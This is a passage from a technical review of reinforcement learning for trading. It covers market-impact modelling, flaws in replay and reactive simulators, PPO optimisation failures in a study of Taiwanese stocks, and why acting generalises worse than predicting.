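The last total is 8.9 basis points of the $500,000 sold. An agent that traded its whole portfolio once a day at that cost would lose about 20% a year.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) call the loss from using up waiting orders "direct impact". A simulator can calculate it from a recorded book. Indirect impact, here the extra $202.50, comes from other traders' reactions. No recording contains it, because the later orders in the record come from people who never saw the agent's sale. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* that the recorded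 book also becomes less realistic the more the agent trades. More history would not help, because a real market can't run both with and without the agent's order.

### At what size impact starts to matter

Large investors usually split an order into many small trades. Many studies have measured how far the price moves between the first trade and the last, and they roughly agree on a formula called the square-root law. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, gives it as

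average price shift = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here *Q* is the size of the whole order, *V* is the volume traded in the stock that day, and σ is the stock's daily volatility. The constant *Y* is close to 1.

According to *The two square root laws of market impact* (2023), the shift also grows with the square root of the amount traded so far. The average trading cost per share is therefore about two thirds of the final shift. For very small orders the relation is closer to a straight line, and *Order flow and price formation* (2021) puts the boundary at about 0.05% of daily volume. The table applies these rules to a stock with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion in daily volume, and leaves out fees and the spread.

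| Order | Share of daily volume | Final price shift | Cost to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.001% | 0.09 basis points | 4 cents |
| $500,000 | 0.05% | 4.5 basis points | $150 |
| $10 million | 1% | 20 basis points | $13,300 |
| $100 million | 10% | 63 basis points | $422,000 |

A replay simulator's assumption is harmless for the small trader in the first row. But in a stock that trades only $1 million a day, the same $10,000 order would be 1% of the volume and would shift the price by 20 basis points if the volatility were the same. For comparison, all the orders visible in a stock's book at one moment typically add up to about 1% of a day's volume, according to *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018).

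The trade size at which impact matters also depends on the agent's expected profit. If that is 5 basis points per trade, impact in this stock cancels it at about 0.14% of daily volume, or $1.4 million. An agent with an expected profit of 5% from holding a stock for a year could trade far more. In the order-book experiment on Chinese stocks, each order was 0.5% of the previous day's volume. At a volatility of 2%, that implies an average cost of about 9 basis points, though the even-paced benchmark would have incurred it too.

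Execution studies often state the limit as a participation rate, the trader's share of all trading while the order is active. In *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing*, Maciejewski (2026) replayed about 246 sessions of S&P 500 futures from 2025. His non-learning trading rules bought and sold 100 contracts at a time in a simulator without impact. He calls that simplification "mild" at a participation rate of 4.5% and "strained" at 6.9%. Both labels are judgements, because a simulator without impact cannot measure the impact it leaves out.

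The Bitcoin study by Ardaiz and colleagues went well past that range. Their agents sold 20 units when the ten visible price levels typically held 20.9, and in 46% of the five-minute intervals the visible book held less than the whole order. The simulator filled the excess at slightly lower prices. Since the ten levels spanned only 0.6 basis points, selling more than the visible book held cost almost nothing. After the researchers reduced random exploration, one type of agent sold at an average cost of 0.01 basis points, a result they describe as "attainable only because the replay is frictionless".

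### Profits that exist only in the simulator

A simulator's errors may help or hurt a fixed trading rule by chance, but training searches for whatever raises the score, so it favours policies that the errors help. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, warns of policies that are profitable "only because the simulator is permissive".

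One such error is a fill at a price that nobody could have obtained in time. It can come from the look-ahead mistakes that inflate any backtest, or from ignoring the delay between seeing a price and reaching the exchange. When Maciejewski added a delay of five thousandths of a second, the cost of a rule that chases other people's trades rose from 0.087 to 0.296 ticks per contract (a tick is the smallest possible price change, here worth $12.50). An agent that decides once a day can ignore such delays.

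Limit orders create a less obvious problem. An agent that buys at the best bid pays less than the mid-price, so if a simulator fills every such order, the agent makes a small profit on each one. In a real market, these orders are most likely to be filled when the price is about to drop.

Suppose the spread is one tick and the mid-price is equally likely to rise or fall by one tick. The agent offers to buy at the best bid, half a tick below the mid-price. If the price falls, sellers fill the order and the agent loses half a tick. If the price rises, the agent gains one and a half ticks, but only if somebody sold to it before the rise. A simulator that fills the order every time shows an average profit of half a tick. But if the order actually fills in only 20% of the rises, the agent loses an average of 0.17 ticks per filled order.

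DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, proves that this effect exists in a similar model and confirms it for US Treasury futures using a trading platform's real-time simulator. He reports that market-making strategies that look profitable under common fill assumptions lose money under realistic ones. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) supports this with a live experiment using hundreds of thousands of randomly placed limit orders. The orders with the best returns afterwards tended to be the least likely to fill.

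In Maciejewski's replay, a rule that almost always waited with limit orders paid 0.0955 ticks per contract relative to the mid-price. A rule that traded immediately for about half its quantity paid 0.0952. Waiting for a better price therefore saved nothing on average. A learned agent may do better if it can predict which orders to avoid, but a simulator that fills limit orders too easily would show a saving even if the agent could predict nothing.

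Similarly, an agent trained without trading costs can profit from any pattern in the record, however weak, by trading constantly. A fixed percentage fee discourages this, but it charges the same rate on a $10 million order as on a $1,000 one, so the agent has no reason to split large orders or avoid thinly traded stocks. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* therefore recommends testing strategies at several investor sizes, participation rates and degrees of urgency. It also cites records of institutional trades in which some strategies cost less than pessimistic models predict, so a simulator can overstate costs too.

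### Buying slowly and selling at once

An agent can also exploit a formula that developers add to recorded prices to simulate the impact of its trades. Suppose each trade shifts the price permanently by one cent times the square root of the number of shares. An agent buys nine shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by a cent, from $10.00 to $10.09. Even if it pays the raised price every time, its average cost is $10.05. It then sells all nine at once, which lowers the price by only three cents (√9 = 3), to $10.06. Even at that lower price, it makes a cent per share without predicting anything.

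The formula wrongly applies the square root to each trade separately. In real markets, the square-root law applies to the whole order, however many pieces the trader splits it into.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether an agent would learn to exploit such a formula. In its artificial market, a trade of *v* units shifts the price permanently by θ|v|^0.1, so doubling a trade's size increases the shift by only 7%. The trader also pays a temporary cost that rises with the size of each trade. A DDPG agent that observed its position, the time and the price trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps. It had to end each episode with no position, and it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

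In 1,000 new simulations, these round trips made a statistically significant average profit at low (p = 0.001) and intermediate (p = 0.01) volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers based on Microsoft's share price, the profit was not significant (p = 0.40). A given sequence of trades has the same expected profit at any volatility, but larger random price moves make that profit harder to learn and to detect. The highest level may also be too high, because the study appears to apply the volatility of a whole order to each of the 21 steps.

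The agent may have found the pattern because of its reward rather than the flaw in the formula. The reward counts money spent on purchases as income, which encourages buying at every step, and the rule that the agent must end with no position then forces a sale. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent traded in the opposite direction. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents discover such flaws unaided. It is better evidence that the flaws exist, because a standard optimiser given the same formula made more than four times the agent's average profit at low volatility.

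Researchers can rule out some of these loopholes mathematically before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Gatheral that links the shape of an impact formula to how quickly the impact must fade to prevent free profits from round trips. Many improvised formulas fail this condition.

### Simulators that react

Several recent studies keep the recorded prices but add a temporary price impact from the agent's trades. *RL-Exec* (2025) replays Bitcoin order books and lowers the agent's selling price after each sale, by an amount that shrinks over the following steps. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) shifts recorded average prices by a formula fitted separately to each stock. Large orders therefore get the agent a worse price, but the other traders in the record still don't react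 to it.

Artificial traders, unlike recorded ones, can react to the agent's orders. Cheridito and Weiss trained an agent in a simulated order book with traders who place random orders, traders who respond to imbalances between buyers and sellers, and one large trader with a position to buy or sell. Both kinds of impact arise from these traders' behaviour, so the simulation doesn't need a formula for them. But *Towards Realistic Market Simulations* (2021) notes that a real stock market has thousands of participants with secret strategies. Developers therefore have to guess the rules for their artificial traders, and an agent can learn to exploit those rules. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mizuta in which a learning algorithm found that it could push the price up, wait for artificial trend-followers to buy, and sell to them. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) proposes an environment for several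 learning agents, which makes fixed habits less of a problem, but agents that learn in a simulation may not behave like real traders.

A third approach fits a model to recorded order flow. In the queue-reactive model that Espana and colleagues use, the orders waiting at each price form a queue. New orders, cancellations and trades arrive randomly at rates that depend on the queue's length, so an agent that empties a queue changes the rates of later events.

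What the agent learns can depend heavily on a single estimated number. Suppose it buys everything at the best ask. In the next event, the mid-price changes on average by

½ × [θ(2 − r) − 1] ticks

where θ is the probability that the market's underlying reference price follows the move, and *r* is the probability that the whole book then refills around the new price. Espana and colleagues take θ = 0.7 and *r* = 0.85 from data on one French stock from 2010 to 2012. With these values, the price falls back by about a tenth of a tick. If *r* were 0.5, it would rise slightly further instead, although over longer periods prices fell back under almost all settings. Their agent beat standard execution methods, but they tested it in the same kind of model that had trained it.

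The basic queue-reactive model also treats price levels as independent of each other and all orders at a level as the same size. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (Bodor and Carlier, 2025) removes both simplifications with a neural network fitted to three months of trading in German government bond futures. The simulated market reproduces the square-root law, which developers of an execution agent would need. But the network still learns reactions from the orders in its data, so its response to a much larger order is an extrapolation.

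Coletta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism in market simulators. A simulator is realistic in isolation if its data looks like real data when no outside agent takes part. It has interactive realism if the market also responds plausibly to an agent. Replaying recorded data is perfectly realistic in isolation but has no interactive realism. The researchers examined LOBGAN, a neural network that generates the next order from the recent state of the market. Its price responses looked plausible, but limit orders unexpectedly moved the price more than market orders did, and a very simple market-making strategy made consistently large profits. The researchers then attacked the simulator with handwritten and learned strategies, and used the weaknesses they found to build more robust versions.

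A small trial with real money doesn't require a model of other traders, but it is too slow and costly for the thousands of episodes that training requires. It is also a poor guide to the effect of large orders. By the figures in the table above, a $10,000 order shifts the price by 0.09 basis points, which is too little to detect against ordinary price movements without a great many trades. Even if a developer measured that shift perfectly, scaling it in proportion to order size would predict a shift of 89 basis points for a $10 million order, over four times what the square-root law gives. If the developer detected no shift and assumed there was none, the agent would learn to ignore how the size of its orders affects the price.

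## Do the agents fail even at what they were trained to do?

Overfitting, distribution shift and simulator error can make an agent with a good training score do badly later, but they don't explain a bad training score. Overfitting raises the training score. If an agent does poorly on the prices it was trained on, the more likely problem is an optimisation failure, meaning that the training algorithm never found a good policy.

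Lin and colleagues looked for this failure directly in their November 2026 study of 100 PPO agents trading 103 Taiwanese stocks. The agents trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and were tested on data from January 2025 to July 2026. Each day, an agent's network scores every stock, and the simulator puts all the money into the 15 stocks with the highest scores.

### Random picks with the same turnover

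In the test period, 29 of the 100 agents beat buy-and-hold. The median agent gained 189.7%, about 50 percentage points less than buy-and-hold. Trading costs explain only part of this gap. With the costs refunded and the holdings unchanged, the median agent would still have trailed by 21 points, and only 39 agents would have beaten buy-and-hold.

To judge the agents' stock picks, Lin and colleagues compared them with 200 random portfolios that traded about as much as the agents did. Each portfolio held 15 random stocks for 9.5 days on average before switching to a new random 15. Sales and purchases together came to 18.8% of the portfolio per day, compared with 18.7% for the median agent. Random portfolios redrawn every day would have made the comparison unfair, because trading costs cut their median gain to 29.9%.

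These random portfolios had a median gain of 189.1%, almost the same as the agents' median. Before costs, an agent picked at random had a 52% chance of beating a random portfolio, with a 95% interval from 44% to 60%. The agents may therefore have had a modest advantage, but the test did not detect one. The stocks they held earned 1.50 basis points a day more than the average stock, but trading cost them 2.81 basis points a day.

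Of the agents, 29% beat buy-and-hold, compared with 11.5% of the random portfolios, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The two groups had the same median, so the agents' results were probably more spread out rather than better overall. That could happen if each agent kept choosing the same few stocks.

The agents' inputs did contain useful information. A momentum rule that each day held the 15 stocks with the highest returns over the past 60 days gained 308.4% after costs, with about the same turnover. The network already receives a figure very similar to this 60-day return for every stock. However, trading one day later would have reduced the rule's gain to 214.7%, less than buy-and-hold.

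Better settings did not solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues varied eight settings one at a time, chose a learning rate three times higher, and trained 100 new agents with it. In validation, the median lead over the equal-weight portfolio rose from 6.0 to 13.3 points (p = 0.0008). In the test period, 35 of the new agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 before, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.36).

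### Losing on the training data

Test results like these could still come from overfitting, but the training scores make that unlikely as the main cause. The agents were trained to maximise

R = 15 × Σ [ log(1 + agent's daily return after costs) − log(1 + equal-weight daily return) ]

where the sum runs over all days. An agent that exactly matches a daily rebalanced equal-weight portfolio, which pays no costs in this formula, scores 0. Subtracting the equal-weight return does not change which policy is best, because the agent cannot affect it.

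Over the training years, the median agent scored −10.98, which means it ended with about half as much money as the equal-weight portfolio (e^(−10.98/15) ≈ 0.48). Lin and colleagues also drew 20,000 random sets of 15 stocks, bought each set once and never traded again. These portfolios had a median score of +0.92. Trading costs account for about 6.4 of the difference and worse stock selection for about 4.6.

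The table converts the agents' median results into yearly returns relative to the equal-weight portfolio, so that the two periods can be compared.

| Version of each agent | Training years | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by validation score | −12.0% | −6.8% |
| Final version after training | −10.7% | −17.8% |

The versions chosen by validation score trailed the benchmark by less on new data than in training, so they show no generalisation gap on this measure. The final versions did worse on new data, which could reflect some overfitting, a change in the market or bad luck. But even on the training data, both versions trailed the benchmark by more than 10% a year.

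### Teaching the same network by example

To test whether the network was unable to represent a good policy, Lin and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate the momentum rule. They used supervised learning, so instead of a reward, the network received the right answer for each state, which was the 15 stocks the rule would buy. In later rounds, the network chose the portfolios itself, and the researchers added the states it reached, with the rule's answers, to the training data so that it could learn to recover from its own mistakes.

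Of 32 such copies, 25 beat buy-and-hold in the test period, and the median gain was 341.3%. They were loose copies, sharing 7 to 10 of their 15 stocks with the rule on an average day, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

This does not show that an investor could have earned those profits, because Lin and colleagues chose the momentum rule knowing that it had worked in the test period. The copies' training scores are better evidence because they do not depend on that period.

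| Strategy | Return over training years | Median R |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random stocks, never traded | 377% | +0.92 |
| Copies of the momentum rule | 367% | +0.59 |
| Equal weight, rebalanced daily without costs | 349% | 0 |
| Momentum rule | 299% | −1.77 |
| Eight of the copies after further training with PPO | 158% | −8.40 |
| The 100 PPO agents | 116% | −10.98 |

The network can therefore represent policies that score far higher than those PPO found, on the same data and by the measure PPO optimizes, so the agents' low scores are not due to a lack of capacity.

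PPO also failed to keep a good policy when it started with one. Lin and colleagues trained eight of the copies with PPO for another 600 episodes. The eight copies' median training score fell from +0.89 to −8.40, and the number that beat buy-and-hold in the test period fell from seven to three.

The momentum rule was worth moving away from. In the training years, it gained 532% before costs but only 299% after them, less than the equal-weight portfolio. A working optimiser would have improved on the copies, but PPO made them much worse.

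One possible cause of the collapses was the value network, which PPO uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Imitation does not train this network, so Lin and colleagues trained it first in five of the eight runs, but those runs collapsed too. This does not fully rule out the value network as the cause, because the extra training reduced its errors by only 18% to 36% in four runs and increased them in the fifth.

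### Noise that causes trades

PPO explores by adding random noise to the network's outputs. Suppose two stocks have almost equal scores and rank 15th and 16th. A little noise can reverse their order, so the simulator sells one and buys the other. Each swap trades two fifteenths of the portfolio, which costs 2 basis points at 0.15% per trade. One needless swap a day would cost about 5% a year.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect by running the eight copies over the training years with and without noise, with learning turned off. The noise raised daily turnover from 21.5% to 49.9%, although on average the copies held nearly the same stocks. Their median score fell from +0.89 to −8.59, almost entirely because of the extra trading costs. PPO learns from noisy runs like these, so a policy that would score well without noise gets a low score during training.

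To test whether noise was the main problem, the researchers cut its standard deviation from 0.368 to 0.1 and repeated the further training on all eight copies. They had decided in advance to count a run as a success if it still shared at least seven stocks with the momentum rule and scored no more than 2 below its starting copy. None of the eight runs met both conditions.

The change may have been a poor test of the idea. Early in training, it lowered turnover only from 47.8% to 35.1%. With less noise, even a small shift in the network's outputs greatly changes the probability of a given action. The share of updates that reached PPO's limit on how much that probability can change rose from 4.8% to 41.8%.

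### Credit for stocks the agent did not buy

The second suspected cause is the way PPO assigns credit. The network outputs 103 stock scores and one number for how much money to invest, which the simulator ignores. If a day goes well, PPO makes all 104 numbers more likely, including the scores of the 88 stocks the agent did not buy. Those scores affected the result only by being too low to reach the top 15, so much of each adjustment may be random.

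Earlier theory supports this concern. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) studied environments that cut actions off at a limit. For example, if an agent can buy at most 100 shares, orders for 120 and 150 have the same effect. They proved that giving credit to the action carried out makes the updates less variable without changing their average. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to any environment that responds only to a transformed version of the action, such as a list of the 15 highest-scoring stocks. These results do not apply exactly to PPO because it limits each update.

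Lin and colleagues changed PPO so that it gave credit only for the 15 stocks the agent bought. They compared this change and the noise reduction with ordinary PPO, starting each time from the same eight copies, whose average training score was +1.40.

| | Average final training score | Runs that beat their starting copy | Stocks shared with momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −9.85 | 0 of 8 | 3.2 of 15 |
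| Less noise | −14.19 | 1 of 8 | 2.7 of 15 |
| Credit only for stocks bought | +5.09 | 5 of 8 | 0.4 of 15 |

The change in credit also failed by the criterion set in advance, because the agents completely abandoned the momentum rule. But it was the only version in which PPO raised its average training score.

Five of the eight runs ended with scores between +10.7 and +21.4, and the other three between −12.3 and −20.0. A score of +21.4 means about four times as much money as the equal-weight portfolio, which could be a sign of memorisation. The test results are inconclusive, with a median gain of 430% for the versions chosen by validation score but 168% for the final versions. Poor credit assignment is therefore a plausible cause of the failure, but the evidence comes from only eight runs, scored on their training data.

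### Limits of the Taiwanese study

All 103 stocks traded throughout the ten years, and the researchers chose them partly with knowledge of how they had performed. This favours portfolios that never trade, because none of their stocks can fail. Lin and colleagues simulated the effect of adding failures to the test period. Buy-and-hold's gain fell to as little as 174.9%, but most of the agents still never beat it. Lin and colleagues report no such check for the training years, where the comparison with untraded portfolios matters most.

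The main test covers a single period in which prices more than tripled, which makes buy-and-hold especially hard to beat. But the median final version also trailed buy-and-hold in 2022, 2023 and 2024, by 4 to 27 points. Individual runs are very unreliable. Five repeats with the same random seed differed by up to 390 points in the test period, because small differences in the order of calculations on the graphics processor can build up during training. The study also covers only one network design and one learning algorithm.

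### Markets with a known best strategy

In a real market, nobody knows the highest score an agent could achieve without seeing the future. Researchers can instead build an artificial market simple enough that they can calculate the best strategy. As in the simulated markets described earlier, an agent's failure there can't be due to a short record or a changing market.

*Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues, 2020) tested DDPG in three such markets. The agent observes its position and a signal that predicts the next return. In the simplest market, 16 agents averaged 98% of the best possible score when the rewards contained no random price moves. When the random moves were ten times as large as the signal, the average fell to 88%, and the worst agent reached 61%. A stock whose daily returns have an autocorrelation of 0.1 has about the same ratio of noise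 to signal, and that would be a fairly strong pattern in a real market.

A limit on the agent's position caused more trouble. Even without noise, training failed for 8 of the 16 agents until Chaouki and colleagues added a smooth penalty for exceeding the limit.

Brini and Tantari (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns*, made the task harder by hiding the signal, so the agents saw only the latest return and their own position. DQN still came close to the best possible profit after about 150,000 steps. PPO also came close on average, but its results varied more. Q-learning, an older method that stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, barely reached half of that profit.

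If each step is a trading day, 150,000 steps are about 600 years. The signals also lasted unusually long, taking 170 or 350 steps to lose half their strength. Brini and Tantari note that DQN has difficulty with very noisy signals that fade within ten days. In their experiments, standard algorithms learned to trade, but under conditions much easier than real markets.

Large amounts of data do not always help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging*, Neagu, Godin and Kosseim (2025) trained eight algorithms on more than 500,000 simulated price paths to hedge an option, a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy a stock later at a fixed price. The best strategy for this task is not known, but the Black–Scholes formula is a standard benchmark. On a measure of risk where lower is better, the formula scored 0.904 and PPO scored 0.944. Six other algorithms, including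 DQN and DDPG, scored between 1.01 and 1.18.

Only one algorithm beat the formula, with a score of 0.811. It calculates directly how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the final loss on each price path. The same calculation is possible in a replay simulator if the formulas for profit and costs are known and the actions are continuous quantities. This algorithm beat the formula with 80 of the 81 combinations of settings tried, while PPO did so with only three. The researchers suggest that the other algorithms performed poorly because the agent receives only one reward, at the end of the year.

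Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, found a more serious failure of PPO. In their simulated market, a broker takes orders from clients and chooses how fast to trade in the open market to reduce the resulting risk. One client has better information about future prices, and the others place random orders. PPO came close to the best strategy when there were no random orders. When random orders were included, the best strategy earned 0.13 on average, while PPO lost about 7, even though the agent could observe everything relevant and had trained for 4 million steps.

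The same network could learn the best actions by imitation, which again suggests that PPO caused the failure. But Wong and Campajola tested this only without the random orders, so the result is weaker evidence about the case in which PPO failed.

They also examined the value network. It could distinguish good situations from bad ones, but it picked the better of two similar actions in only 51.7% of 120 cases, about the rate expected by chance. An episode contains 5,000 decisions, so one decision barely changes the total reward, and even small errors in the estimates can hide its effect. To make the task easier, the researchers used the known solution to rewrite the reward so that each action's expected reward depended only on its distance from the best action. Even this did not reliably improve the results, so delayed rewards cannot be the whole explanation.

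In another experiment, they gave PPO the best strategy for one level of trading costs, then halved the costs and let PPO learn a correction. Unlike in the Taiwanese study, PPO did not ruin the strategy, but it closed only 2.2% of the gap to the best strategy for the lower costs.

Optimisation failures are also common outside finance. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compared the best results agents reached during training with the average results of their learned policies. The best results were two to three times better, which suggests that the agents found good actions but did not learn to repeat them. This comparison needs care in trading, because the best run through a price record includes lucky trades that an agent could repeat only by memorising the prices.

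### Three scores to compare before naming a cause

Readers can often narrow down the cause of a poor result by comparing the agent's training score, a simple benchmark's score over the same training period, and the agent's score on new data. The agent and the benchmark should pay the same costs, and the scores should use the measure the agent was trained to maximise, or one close to it. The benchmark's score on new data also shows whether the new period was harder in general.

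The table shows the results of this check for the Taiwanese agents and for the Bitcoin and dam agents described earlier. The dam figures are shares of the highest possible profit.

| | Training: agent | Training: benchmark | New data: agent | New data: benchmark | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese stocks, median PPO agent | 116% | 349% | 190% | 219% | Optimisation failure |
| Bitcoin, PPO | 256,989% | 3,518% | 190% | 289% | Overfitting |
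| Dam, absolute price inputs | 75% | 51% | 29% | 37% | Distribution shift |

If an agent trails the benchmark in training, its developers should first examine the optimiser, the reward and the network. An imitation test can help show whether the network is the problem. Measures against overfitting are unlikely to help such an agent, since they usually lower the training score further.

If an agent is well ahead in training but behind on new data, the likely causes are overfitting and distribution shift. These three scores are not enough to distinguish between the two, but the timing of the drop can help, as it did for the Bitcoin and dam agents.

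An agent that has memorised its training prices should beat the benchmark in training by a wide margin, so merely beating it there does not prove that the optimiser worked well. Overfitting and optimisation failure can also occur together, as they did for plain PPO in the order-book experiment on Chinese stocks.

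## Why is it harder to generalise in acting than in predicting?

A model that forecasts tomorrow's price can overfit, and so can an agent that trades on the forecast, but an agent that makes a sequence of decisions has further ways to fail on new data. It may never have learned what to do after a mistake, and its mistakes can lead it into situations it did not meet in training. When it searches for the best action, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. These failures can happen even if the optimiser works well.

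### A guessing game

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates the difference between predicting and acting with a game. An agent sees a picture and has to name what it shows. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right.

Suppose the agent sees a new picture and correctly judges that it shows a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. If it had only one guess, it should say "shirt". With repeated guesses, the result depends on what it does after a miss:

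| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 1 in 60% of cases, but never succeeds in the other 40% |
| Pick labels at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 3 |
| Pick labels at random in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities | 2.7 |
| Start with the most likely label and eliminate wrong guesses | 1.5 |

An agent that guesses a label with probability *q* each time needs 1/*q* guesses on average to reach it. Sampling by probability therefore takes 0.6/0.6 + 0.3/0.3 + 0.1/0.1 = 3 guesses on average, the same as choosing uniformly at random among the three labels. The agent finds shirts quickly but needs ten guesses on average for a dress. Taking square roots changes the probabilities to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the agent finds rare labels sooner and common ones slightly later. Elimination takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 guesses on average.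 Ghosh and colleagues prove that elimination is the best strategy for an agent that remembers its guesses, and that square-root sampling is best for one that does not, if later guesses count as much as earlier ones.

Ordinary training leads to the first strategy. By the end of training, the agent can label every training picture correctly, so the best policy is to give the same answer each time. Training doesn't teach it what to do after a wrong guess, because it no longer makes any.

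Ghosh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories, with a limit of 20 guesses per picture. When a DQN agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit. Two other agents, one that guessed at random after a first miss and one that eliminated wrong labels, did equally well on the training pictures but better on new ones. Suppose each wrong guess loses one point, and two agents have the same predictive accuracy, with first guesses that are right for 90% of new pictures. An agent that repeats its first guess would lose an average of 2 points per picture (10% × 20), while one that eliminates wrong labels would lose at most 0.9 on average (10% × 9), since there are only nine wrong labels.

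### Limited training hides part of the world

The picture in this game contains all the information the agent needs. But an agent that has seen too few pictures can't read the label from it, so the label is in effect hidden. Decision theorists call a problem with hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Poker is an example, since a player cannot see the other players' cards. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an epistemic POMDP because what hides the information is the agent's lack of knowledge. It works as follows:

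1. Before training, the agent assigns a probability to every environment it might be in.
2. The training data changes these probabilities. Several environments usually remain possible, because they agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.
3. At the start of each new episode, chance picks one of the remaining environments according to these probabilities. The agent acts in it until the episode ends, without being told which one it is.

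If the probabilities in step 1 are right, a policy's expected score in this imaginary problem equals its expected score on new data. Standard training solves a different problem, in which the agent knows exactly which environment it is in.

When an agent doesn't know which market it is in, its best choice can differ from the best choice in every market it might face. Suppose a price record leaves two possibilities equally likely. In one market, a stock rises by an average of 0.3% on the day after a fall. In the other, it drops by another 0.3% on average. A one-day bet costs 0.1%, so the right bet earns an average of 0.2% and the wrong one loses 0.4%. An agent that knew its market would bet after every fall. An agent that doesn't know would lose an average of 0.1% with either bet, so it should stay in cash, even though cash is not the best choice in either market. Ghosh and colleagues use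 an example with the same proportions to prove that such cases exist. An agent trained on the record would not learn to stay in cash, but would learn whichever bet happened to earn more in that record.

A policy can also be right in most of the possible environments and still lose on average. If it earns 1 point per step in 99% of them and loses 150 per step in the other 1%, its expected score is −0.51 per step. An agent that followed this policy on a random half of its steps and did nothing on the others would lose half as much.

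Some algorithms, including many versions of PPO, reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. This can help an agent without memory, as in the guessing game. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation, and a general bonus for randomness does not adjust for that. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such methods can also do arbitrarily badly.

### Four linked policies

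Nobody can list every environment consistent with the training data, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated the list with an ensemble. Their 2021 method, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), trains a PPO policy on each of four overlapping, randomly drawn sets of training levels. It combines the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. An action therefore remains possible if even one policy gives it a high probability. Training penalises each policy for moving far from the combined one.

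They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of video games with computer-generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. Averaged over five random seeds, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Four separate policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so part of the benefit came from linking them. However, LEEP has no memory, so it cannot eliminate wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues call it a crude approximation, since four policies can represent only a few of the possible environments.

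*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives newer evidence that randomness can matter on unfamiliar levels. PPO gives each action a probability, so a trained agent can either choose actions at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The table shows the same agents' average scores on new levels under each method.

| Game | Actions picked at random by PPO's probabilities | Most probable action | All actions equally likely |
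|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, always taking the most probable action was worse than acting blindly. The agent may repeat a failing sequence of moves, like the DQN agent that kept naming the wrong label, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. The agents had also trained for only 8 million steps, so unfinished training, rather than new levels, may explain some of the effect. In Fruitbot, however, randomness lowered the score.

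### Copying errors that accumulate

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A policy that copies the record nearly perfectly can still do badly when it acts by itself. For example, a self-driving car trained to copy a careful driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver never went there, so the record contains no example of how to steer back, and the car is more likely to make another error.

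Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. Suppose an agent copying an expert has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake in any situation the expert would meet. In the worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is also wrong. Over 100 decisions, the agent then averages about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later decisions. Over 200 decisions, the worst-case average rises to about 19, almost four times as many. A longer episode gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake and more decisions to get wrong afterwards, so with *H* decisions and an error rate of ε, the worst-case total is of order εH².

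One remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The copy acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the copy reached, and these actions are added to the training data. If the expert could recover from a single bad action with little added loss, the total loss then grows only in proportion to *H*. Lin and colleagues used the same idea when they taught their network to imitate the momentum rule.

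Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can also achieve a loss proportional to *H*, which makes the problem look less severe for some tasks. The result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the copy uses one set of weights for all time steps, and that the set of policies it can learn includes the expert's. The copy must also train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. The probability that the copy departs from the expert at any point in an episode is then at most of order ln|Π|/*n*, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *n* the number of recorded episodes. Even if everything goes wrong after a departure, the loss is at most *H* times that probability.

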